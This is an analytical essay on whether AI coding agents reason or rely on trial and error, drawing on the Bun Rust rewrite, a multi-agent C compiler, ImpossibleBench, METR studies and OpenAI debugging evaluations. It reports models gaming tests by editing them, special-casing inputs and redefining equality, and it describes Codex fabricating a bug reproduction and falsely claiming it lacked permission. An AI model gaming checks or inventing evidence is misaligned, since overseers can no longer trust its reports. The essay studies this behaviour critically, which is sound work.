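Bun is a program for running, packaging and testing JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026, Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at a time, and cost roughly $165,000 at list prices.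 Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result.

The agents got their verdicts from three places:

- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors once the first draft was complete.
- Bun's test suite has about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million separate checks. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated itself.
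- The old Zig code showed what each new file was supposed to do.

Sumner designed the process around these. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. When agents repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

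The agents wrote the first draft without trial and error. Sumner had banned them from running the compiler at that stage because it was too slow, so they translated the whole program before any of it worked. After that, they worked by trial and error. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Two more agents reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then freed the memory that held it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer pointed out that the library closes connections a moment later, so it would use the freed memory and then free it again. The reviewer found the fault by working out the order of events, the kind of code reasoning that Liu and colleagues looked for in agents' logs.

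#### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes that code from the version that users get. One `debug_assert!` contained code that added a file to a list, so the file was missing from the list for users, but not in the debug builds that developers tested.

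In another case, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 or another large number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but the test suite evidently had none that large.

The compiler's checks also have gaps. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which switches off some memory checks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such places a week after Sumner merged the translation. Sumner says these places contain about 4% of the code and that many are unavoidable calls to libraries in other languages.

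Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say that the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't rule out changes. Some changes could be legitimate. For example, one test failed because it expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully. Without a list of the changes and the reasons for them, it is hard to know whether, or how far, the developers weakened the tests.

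The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Tero Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Work clearly remained after the translation passed every test in 11 days, though the delay doesn't show that the translation was faulty, since the release also added many features.

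Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams could do a similar rewrite if they have an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, but few projects have both.

### A C compiler from 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his agents a harder task, with no existing program to translate. Without internet access, they had to write a compiler for the programming language C that could compile the Linux kernel. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the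 suites he tried.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler tests and wrote scripts that built well-known programs. He kept the test output short so that it would not fill the agents' context. He also gave the agents an option to run a small random sample of the tests, because otherwise they would spend hours running them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that every change had to pass.

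This worked well while there were many separate failures to fix. Then the agents started on the Linux kernel, a single task that could only pass or fail. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the script could give some of those files back to GCC and try again, until it had narrowed down which files caused the failure. This let each agent work on a different set of files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search method.

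This applies the idea of `git bisect` to files instead of past versions. It turned one uninformative failure into many small ones with known locations. The agents knew enough to fix the bugs, but Carlini thought of the experiment. That supports the claim that models are weak at choosing informative tests, at least as of early 2026 and when nobody prompts them to look for one.

#### Did it work only on its own tests?

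Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and the agents' design documents. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He thinks the agents made several design choices to pass tests rather than to handle C in general, and concludes that the compiler won't work well beyond its test suite.

John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose group makes tools for testing compilers, collected evidence on this. One tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, which a tester compiles with two compilers to see whether the results differ. Another, YARPGen, also predicts what each of its programs should print. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but an earlier report on GitHub had found that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 unfamiliar programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

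Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. Each time the compiler made a mistake, he used a tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug. In one case, the compiler treated −8 as negative where C's rules for unsigned numbers require 4,294,967,288. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 new programs from each program generator revealed no more mistakes. If the true error rate were above about 1 in 67,000 programs, the chance of seeing no mistakes in that many programs would be less than 5%.

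Lattner was therefore right that the original compiler had not generalised, but its design didn't prevent it from doing so. Regehr says the compiler could easily have been so specialised to its original tests that no reasonable number of fixes would have helped. His result covers only the parts of C that the two tools use. He also points out that Codex's training data contains many C compilers, so the project provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems.

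The agents never got some other parts of the compiler to work. For Linux to start on an ordinary PC, the compiler has to generate 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took more than 60, so their compiler leaves that step to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix this and several other limitations but did not fully succeed, and his attempts often broke something that had worked.

Both projects fit what the trial-and-error argument predicts when tests are strong. But the simplest form of that argument can't fully explain them, because choosing among random edits could not produce half a million lines of code that nearly work. Neither project shows what agents do without a million checks or an established compiler to compare with.

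### Tests that agents write for themselves

If a project has no good tests, an agent can write some. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this helps. Four models wrote short Python programs, wrote ten tests for each, ran them and revised any program that failed. The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter marking. The models saw the details of each failed test.

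| Stage | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| After two rounds of repair with the benchmark's tests | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| After two rounds of repair with the model's own tests | 85.4% | 79.3% |

Models improved their programs when they had real tests, but made them worse when they relied on tests they had written themselves. About 90% of GPT-4o's tests had the right expected output, but all ten tests for a problem were right only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of problems, a correct program would fail at least one test, and the model might then break the program trying to pass that test.

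A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. If mistakes in the tests are independent of mistakes in the programs, 41% of the correct programs fail a test. Correct programs make up 87.8% of the total, so about 36% of all programs are correct but fail. Only 12.2% are wrong, so even if the tests catch all of those, about three-quarters of the failures are false alarms.

On harder problems, more of the programs are wrong, so a failed test is more likely to mean a real error. GPT-4o solved 46.0% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt. With equally accurate tests, only about a quarter of the failures would be false alarms. Its score rose to 49.1% after two rounds in which it learned only that a test had failed. Chen and colleagues also had models examine the values inside a running program, without comparing its output with the models' own predictions, and report that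 this helped on both easy and hard problems.

These models date from 2024, but weak tests remain a common complaint. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu (2026) writes that people who care about testing rate the tests models write by default as between worthless and marginally useful. Luu prefers fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs, as Regehr's tools do. He finds that fuzzers written by models miss basic cases but usually uncover real bugs within minutes. He is one experienced engineer describing his own work, without a measured comparison.

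DeskCheck's gain from making agents reason about unusual inputs before they wrote tests suggests that some of this weakness is avoidable.

### A bug reproduction that was fake

Luu also describes a case where he was the only check on the agent's answers. In mid-2025, he asked Codex to find which change had broken part of a user interface. The code had no tests, so `git bisect` couldn't run automatically. Codex first named a change made after the period he had specified, which was impossible, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next answer was plausible. When Luu asked for proof, Codex said it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

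Luu asked for a video of the real program. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission to record one, but offered a recording made in a test browser. The video showed the feature working before the change Codex had blamed and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious and tried both versions by hand. He found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected result, and that the change was not the cause.

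Luu had asked for the right evidence, since a feature broken by a change should work before the change and fail after it. But the same agent produced both the explanation and the evidence, so the evidence could not refute the explanation. He now asks several agents with different instructions to check an alleged bug, and has some of them examine both the video and the code behind it. He says this substantially reduces false reports.

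### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

An agent can pass the tests for an ordinary task honestly or by cheating, and a pass alone doesn't show which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules out honest passes by changing the tests for programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradict the task descriptions. For example, a changed test might require a function to return 6 when the description specifies 5. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

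On one version of the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests or wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the required answers. Others redefined equality so that a comparison would succeed, or made a function count its calls and return a different answer each time. More capable models generally cheated more.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, but it also removes feedback that agents need for honest debugging. Stricter instructions also reduced it, as did letting the agent report that a task was impossible. GPT-5 had the same abilities under every set of instructions, so a change in its cheating rate must reflect what it was trying to achieve.

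The earlier calculation for faulty oracles assumed that wrong patches pass by accident at a fixed rate. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the tests can greatly increase that rate, and more attempts give it more chances to find one.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Patches that pass the tests without exploiting flaws in them can still be poor. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to add them to the project. It published the results in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted.

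Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written.

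Some of the rejected half may still have been correct, because a maintainer may reject a working fix that duplicates existing code or ignores the project's style. Those faults are weak evidence about whether the agent understood the bug. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to respond to the reviews, as a human contributor would. But a benchmark score clearly overstates how much finished work an agent can do. In *It's time to be right*, Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a related complaint about pass@10, that one correct attempt in ten reveals little if the other nine are wrong in ways that users won't notice.

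### What does a time horizon measure?

METR's time horizons also depend on scoring by tests. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in a day and a half.

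Cheating can change the result enormously. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. If *β* is 0.6 and these attempts alone determine the curve, the horizon depends on how METR treats the four:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 out of 10 | 3.9 hours |
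| Leave those attempts out | 3 out of 6 | 16 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 out of 10 | 66 hours |

The same attempts give results that differ by a factor of 17. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR said none of these was a robust measurement. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even without the cheating.

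#### Has any model met the sceptic's mark?

Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached Cole Wyeth's range of 8 to 16 hours on "realistic SWE tasks". METR has since put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and the lowest figure for Sol is above 8 hours. So models have met the numerical part of his test, though the Sol estimate adds little support.

No measurement clearly meets the "realistic" part. Ruthenis's objection about clean environments still applies, and METR's own merge study shows how much automatic scoring can miss. A better measurement would use tasks of that length from working projects and have maintainers decide whether the results are acceptable.

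The Bun translation was a realistic project that would have taken humans far longer than 16 hours. But it was a single project that Sumner chose, supervised closely and wrote about after it succeeded. Estimating a 50% time horizon requires a success rate across similar projects, including those that failed.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark behind much of the evidence about coding agents. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. About 36% of the 138 had tests that required a specific implementation detail. In one, the test called a new function by a name that the task description never mentioned. Another 19% or so had tests for features that weren't in the description.

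At least 82 of the 500 tasks are therefore faulty. If their tests rejected every correct patch that didn't match the original, a model that correctly fixed every bug would score at most 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to guess the missing details or have memorized them. Memorization is a real possibility, because OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions.

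OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark and suggested SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that one too, and again found tests that reject correct patches.

The audits weaken the case against models because some apparent failures of reasoning were not failures. Without checking the tests, nobody can tell how many of the 26 tasks that every submitted system failed are too hard for the systems and how many require inside knowledge to pass. More attempts wouldn't settle this, because the results look the same whether the model can never fix the bug or the tests always reject its correct patch.

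Faulty tests and remembered fixes also weaken the case for models. A high score may include remembered fixes, and success on a task with hidden requirements is a reason to suspect that the model remembered the fix. Scores are therefore poor evidence about how well any model reasons. Comparisons between two scaffolds on the same tasks, such as the DeskCheck experiment, are safer because these problems affect both sides.

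### Does gaming a test show a lack of reasoning?

A critic could argue that cheating is pure trial and error, because training rewards whatever passes, so a model learns tricks that pass and can use them without understanding the problem. This is plausible for the simplest tricks, such as returning a fixed answer for a known test input, which takes almost no thought.

But many of the cheats required the model to work out how the checker operates. To make a function return a different answer on its third call, a model has to notice that two tests conflict and predict the order in which they will run. Codex had to work out what Luu would accept as proof, then build an environment that would produce it. These explicit predictions about an unfamiliar situation were good enough to fool the checker. In these cases, the model reasoned about how to satisfy the checker instead of how to fix the bug.

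A model that takes a shortcut may or may not be able to solve the real problem. When Sumner asked his agents to get every part of Bun to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them. A few hours later the stand-ins stopped appearing, and the agents went on to write code that passed the full test suite, so they had been able to do the work from the start.

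Carlini's agents handed the 16-bit step to GCC for a different reason. They had tried to write it themselves and couldn't make it small enough. Codex may also have been unable to do what it was asked, since it gave Luu several wrong answers before inventing its evidence.

A model may cheat whether or not it could have found an honest solution. The final code or video can look the same in both cases, so a cheating run by itself is poor evidence for or against the model's ability to debug. Researchers can find out which case it is by closing the loophole and running the same task again.

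## Can agents debug what cannot be retried cheaply?

Researchers can close a loophole and rerun a coding task because each run takes only minutes. Repeating a failed training run can take days. When a live service goes down, engineers often can't reproduce the failure.

A unit test runs one small piece of code, usually in under a second, and normally gives the same result every time. Now suppose a company has been training a model on a thousand processors for three days when its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data, suddenly jumps. An engineer could change something, restart the training and wait three days to see whether the loss jumps again. Or she could work out what each possible cause would have left in the records:

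| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| A corrupted batch of training data | An earlier run that read the same data in the same order jumped at the same point |
| A faulty processor | One machine's results went wrong before the others' |
| Changes to the weights that were too large | The changes grew for hours before the jump |

She can check all three without restarting anything. If the company saved copies of the model along the way, she may also be able to rerun only the last hour. But she depends on what somebody decided to record before anyone knew what would go wrong.

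In an outage, the cause may also be several systems away from the symptom. Suppose an online shop's checkout page stops loading. The page is waiting for the payment service, which is waiting for a database that has run out of memory. All three systems raise alarms, and customers complain about the page. Restarting the database might get the page working again, but it could also erase the evidence of why the memory ran out. The engineers would learn only that a restart helped, and the same failure could happen again next week.

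The clearest prediction of the trial-and-error argument is that agents will fail on bugs like these. Outsiders can rarely test this because companies keep the bugs and the records private, so much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which other researchers can't repeat.

### Real bugs from OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to solve them. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that such bugs waste compute and slow research down. Many of them require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects progress on them to be an early sign of broader progress in AI research.

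The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks based on real experiments. In these, a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not want) or a badly designed training environment, with no hint about what to look for. The model must first notice that something is wrong, whereas ordinary debugging starts from a known failure.

Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% in April 2026, which was the highest at the time but not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a cheaper model, Terra, did meaningfully better in July. OpenAI plotted Sol's score on a chart without stating the number in the text. Astra improved on Sol in September with 78.05%, so Sol's score should lie between 50.5% and 78.05% if the scoring stayed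 the same.

Astra still scored below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer. According to *2027*, a personal blog post from November 2026, OpenAI has since rated a later model, Astra 6.2, as High. The post is weak evidence, but if it is right, 78.05% is probably no longer the best score.

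Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to solving 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. GPT-5.5's score of 50.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of bugs, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or given partial credit.

#### What counts as solving a bug?

OpenAI describes a pass rule only for a separate analysis of GPT-5.5 and doesn't say whether the main scores follow the same rule. In that analysis, an answer passed if it gave any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. An agent could therefore pass by saying that the fault was in the data-loading code, without explaining it. That would be useful to a researcher, but it falls short of a diagnosis in Zeller's sense, which explains the failure and predicts which change will remove it.

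In the same analysis, OpenAI sorted the bugs by how long each had probably taken an experienced researcher to debug, using what it calls very rough estimates. GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the bugs that had taken longer. This decline is what we would expect if the trial-and-error argument were right, but occasional mistakes adding up over a long investigation would also produce it.

It is unclear from OpenAI's description of the evaluation whether the agents could rerun the experiments. If they could run small versions, fixes for some of these bugs were easier to retry than the bugs' histories suggest. If they had only the code and the old records, a score of 78% is strong evidence against the claim that models can't diagnose a bug without many trials.

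There is no fair human score to compare with Astra's. OpenAI knew the answers because researchers had already solved every bug in the set, so the researchers score 100% by design. They also knew their own experiments and could work on one bug for days. A fair comparison would need researchers who had not seen the bugs before.

OpenAI chose the bugs, ran the models and graded the answers. It has also used the evaluation on several generations of models, so its developers could have improved the models with these kinds of bugs in mind. OpenAI may even have trained the models on internal code that contains some of the fixes, though it has not said so. Still, a rise from about half to more than three-quarters in under five months is hard to explain if models cannot do this kind of debugging at all.

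### The questions that OpenAI retired

OpenAI also used to run a harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, with 20 problems from the company's own research and engineering. Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve, and some had affected large training runs or product launches. They included unexpected drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle coding mistakes. A model could use the code and the files left by the original runs, and had to diagnose and explain the problem in one attempt.

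Models nearly always failed. Of the three models OpenAI compared in April, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* (2026), a review of the system card, gives GPT-5.5's score as 1.7%, which OpenAI showed only in a chart. Mowshowitz cited this drop, along with small gains on two other tests, as evidence that GPT-5.5 was not a sudden leap towards AI that improves itself.

The drop by itself is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse. On 20 problems, 1.7% is about a third of one problem, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts at each. Both scores would fit six attempts per problem, with 7 successes out of 120 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 2 for GPT-5.5. In that case, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. It matters more that both scores were close to zero.

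In July, OpenAI replaced the test after reviewing the problems and finding that some were "not solvable under test conditions". OpenAI doesn't say how many. GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 12% of the solvable problems if 10 of the 20 were impossible, but 58% if 18 were.

A problem could be impossible because a necessary log was missing, or because the team had found the answer by running a new experiment that the model could not run. Failing such a problem is no evidence about the model's reasoning, since a perfect reasoner would also have failed. The 1.7% result includes some of these failures, which weakens it as evidence that GPT-5.5 could not diagnose unfamiliar bugs.

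Low scores on this test were useful to OpenAI, which had been using it as evidence that its models were not yet dangerously good at improving AI. That weakens the suspicion that OpenAI dropped the test because its models were failing it. The description of the fault is plausible, and OpenAI found similar problems in public coding benchmarks. If OpenAI published the number of impossible problems, others could judge how much of the old result still holds.

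GPT-5.5 scored about 30 times higher on the 41 research bugs than on these 20 problems, although both sets came from the same company and contained bugs that had taken people a long time. The 20 problems were probably harder, since whole teams had struggled with them. Some were impossible, and the grading may have been stricter. Either score alone could be misleading about whether models can debug research code.

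### When each trial uses up scarce time

OpenAI has another test in which an agent can run only a few trials, though the task is to improve a model rather than fix a bug. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent gets a small base model, one graphics processor, internet access and five hours. It must train the model to do better on a given benchmark, such as school mathematics problems or short programming tasks. If each training run takes an hour, the agent can do at most five, so its choice of runs matters.

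The score compares the agent's result with the base model and with a reference version that has already had further training to follow instructions:

score = (agent's result − base model's result) / (reference result − base model's result)

If the base model gets 20% on the benchmark, the reference version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent scores 30/40, or 0.75. Results below the base model count as 0, and results above the reference count as 1. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions.

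OpenAI reports that Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments within the time limit. But they often settled on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably carry out a complete training plan across different models and goals. When OpenAI let models reason for longer, some optimised too narrowly for the evaluation, and their results got worse. These findings are close to the better version of the critics' claim, that models choose the wrong trials. They also show that deliberating more before each trial doesn't always lead to a better choice.

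A task can also take a long time even when its trials are easy to repeat. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown security flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack. Astra had standard debugging tools and could use up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, though the experts later found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release.

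Throughout those 41 hours, Astra could test its ideas on a copy of the browser and get clear feedback, because an attack either works or doesn't. The result is therefore compatible with the trial-and-error argument, even though the work was long. It is harder to describe the work as unguided guessing. When GPT-5.5 attempted a similar task in April, it found promising flaws but never completed an attack on a real target. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work, rather than the breadth of the search. Astra seems to have overcome that obstacle, although the two tests were not identical.

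### How often do people have to step in?

Tests with fixed tasks leave out much of what happens when researchers use agents at work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

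In the same report, OpenAI found that over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI used a model to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

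This figure covers only the successes, so agents finished a smaller share of all tasks alone. For example, if they succeeded at 60% of the tasks and people stepped in during 55% of those successes, agents would have completed only 27% of all tasks without help. But agents might have completed some of the tasks where people stepped in anyway, since a researcher may step in just to save time.

The word "intervention" also covers different kinds of help. A researcher might tell the agent that "the bug is in the data, not the model", which is the most important part of the diagnosis, or just approve a request for more computing time, which adds nothing to the diagnosis. OpenAI counts interventions without separating these kinds. To measure how much reasoning people supplied, it would have to sort the messages by what new information they gave the agent.

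In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data as part of an argument that AI probably won't soon improve itself at a runaway pace. He estimates that AI's effect on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam reads OpenAI's figures as showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Smith adds that another writer, Theo Jaffee, reaches a similar conclusion and argues that AI hasn't fully automated even the smaller tasks.

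Naam's reading is reasonable for the typical task, but "over half" implies that agents completed some 4-to-8-hour tasks with no intervention, though the share isn't stated. So agents can sometimes do such work alone, but not yet reliably. That favours the view that models reason unreliably over the view that they lack the ability to do so.

OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Steady progress would produce such a rise, so the finding is compatible with Naam's view, as Smith summarizes it, that there is no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. But the size of the rise is uncertain. Researchers may give agents messier work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and stop giving them the rest, which would exaggerate it. And since a model both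 estimated the difficulty of the tasks and judged the outcomes, its mistakes affect both the difficulty levels and the success rates.

Some evidence about debugging comes from OpenAI, whose staff say informally that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic.

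These changes are harder to produce by training for a benchmark. A researcher whose experiment stayed broken would have had reason to go back to asking people. But the questions that disappeared may have been the easy ones, such as how to fix a setting that many people get wrong. The report doesn't sort the questions by difficulty or show how long the hardest problems now take to solve.

### Diagnosing outages from recorded data

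Outside researchers can study outages more easily than failed training runs, because some companies have released records of theirs. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu and colleagues put together 335 failures from three large business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of data. "RCA" stands for root cause analysis. The data are of three kinds:

- **Metrics** are measurements over time, such as how much memory each machine is using.
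- **Logs** are messages that programs write as they run.
- **Traces** record the path of a single request from one service to the next.

An agent gets a short description of the incident and has to say which component failed, when the failure began, why it happened, or some combination of these. An answer is correct only if every requested part is right, and any start time must be within one minute of the actual one.

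In OpenRCA, the agent can search the recorded data as often as it likes, and each search takes little time. But it can't restart a machine, try a repair or find out whether its answer is right. Without the reliable verdict that usually accompanies quick actions in coding tests, the agent has to decide for itself what its searches show and when it has enough evidence.

The best result in the original study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 38 of the 335 failures (11.34%) with an agent designed for the task. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 had solved about 35% with the benchmark's own scaffold, and stronger models have come out since.

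The scores are low partly because the marking is strict: an answer must get the component, the time and the reason all right. An agent with an independent 70% chance of getting each one right would get all three only 34% of the time. An engineer who knew the right component and reason could probably end the outage even if the time was off by five minutes.

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026) ran five models on all 335 failures and sorted the mistakes in the resulting 1,675 logs into 12 types. Two of the most common were claiming a pattern that was not in the data and stopping before examining all the relevant evidence. All five models, including the most capable, made both mistakes.

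The study attributes these failures more to the agents' shared design than to the individual models. They look like failures of reasoning, since an agent that blames the payment service without checking the database has not considered what else could explain the alarms. But in OpenRCA's agent, one part plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code that searches the data. The planner receives only the other part's report, so it may reason correctly from a poor summary. When the researchers made the two parts share more information, communication failures between them fell by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the instructions alone did not fix the most common mistakes.

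Some of the failures therefore come from too little context, much as discarded notes lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3. The misreadings are harder to attribute to missing context, because the agent had the numbers and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Testing the same models in a scaffold where one agent both plans and reads the data would show how many of the misreadings remain.

IBM's *ITBench* (2025) comes closer to the work of an engineer on call. Researchers deliberately break a running system, and agents can inspect it, attempt a repair and see whether the alarms stop. Leading models of early 2025 resolved fewer than 14% of these incidents. This low rate may mean that a lack of feedback was not the only obstacle in OpenRCA, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

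Engineers on call also know things that aren't in the recorded data. They may remember that a colleague updated the payment service that morning, or that the same database failed in March. An agent that sees only metrics, logs and traces lacks that history. An engineer from another company would lack it too, and would probably struggle with many of the same incidents.
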